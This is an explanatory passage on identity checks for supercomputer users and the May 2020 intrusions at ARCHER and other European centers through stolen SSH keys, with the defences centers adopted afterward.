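A ten-person team needs one live check at an HPCI university center and ten at Fugaku. It may need none on LUMI if the university has already graded everyone's identity assurance. The Japanese systems require more from users, but they check residence and outside employers as well as identity. None of the European checks in the table clearly covers a second employer.

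### The break-ins of May 2020

On May 11, 2020, the operators of ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, shut off access after discovering that intruders had broken into its login computers. The same day, five machines in the German state of Baden-Württemberg closed because of similar incidents. Over the following days, centers in Jülich, Dresden and Garching, near Munich, also cut off users, as did the Swiss national center in Lugano.

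The intruders relied heavily on stolen academic logins. The security team of EGI, a federation of research computing centers, described attackers who moved between centers using compromised credentials for SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. In one of the two incidents EGI reported, the attackers were mining cryptocurrency, while in the other their purpose was unclear. Some connections came from compromised university networks in Poland and China, which is weak evidence of where the attackers were.

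Supercomputer users are unusually exposed to this kind of attack because many have accounts at several centers. A physicist may store an SSH key, a file used in place of a password, on one machine to log in to another. Someone who breaks into the first machine can copy the key and log in to the second as her. She can protect the key with a passphrase, but the second center cannot tell whether she did.

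ARCHER's operators cancelled every existing password and key. When the machine reopened, users needed both a new password and a new key with a passphrase. Leonardo's two-factor login also makes a copied key less useful, because the thief needs a current code. RIKEN's *産業界向け「富岳」利用マニュアル* (2025), a manual for industrial users of Fugaku, describes logging in with an SSH key and recommends a passphrase of at least 15 characters.

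Better identity proofing would not have stopped the 2020 intruders, because they used real researchers' legitimate accounts. Proofing checks a person's identity at enrollment, so it cannot show who is using the account a year later. If a Fugaku user passed her live check in June 2025 and a thief copied her key and passphrase the next month, the thief's jobs would run under her verified identity. Records of who owned each account would still have helped the centers in 2020 to warn the affected researchers and look for their accounts elsewhere.
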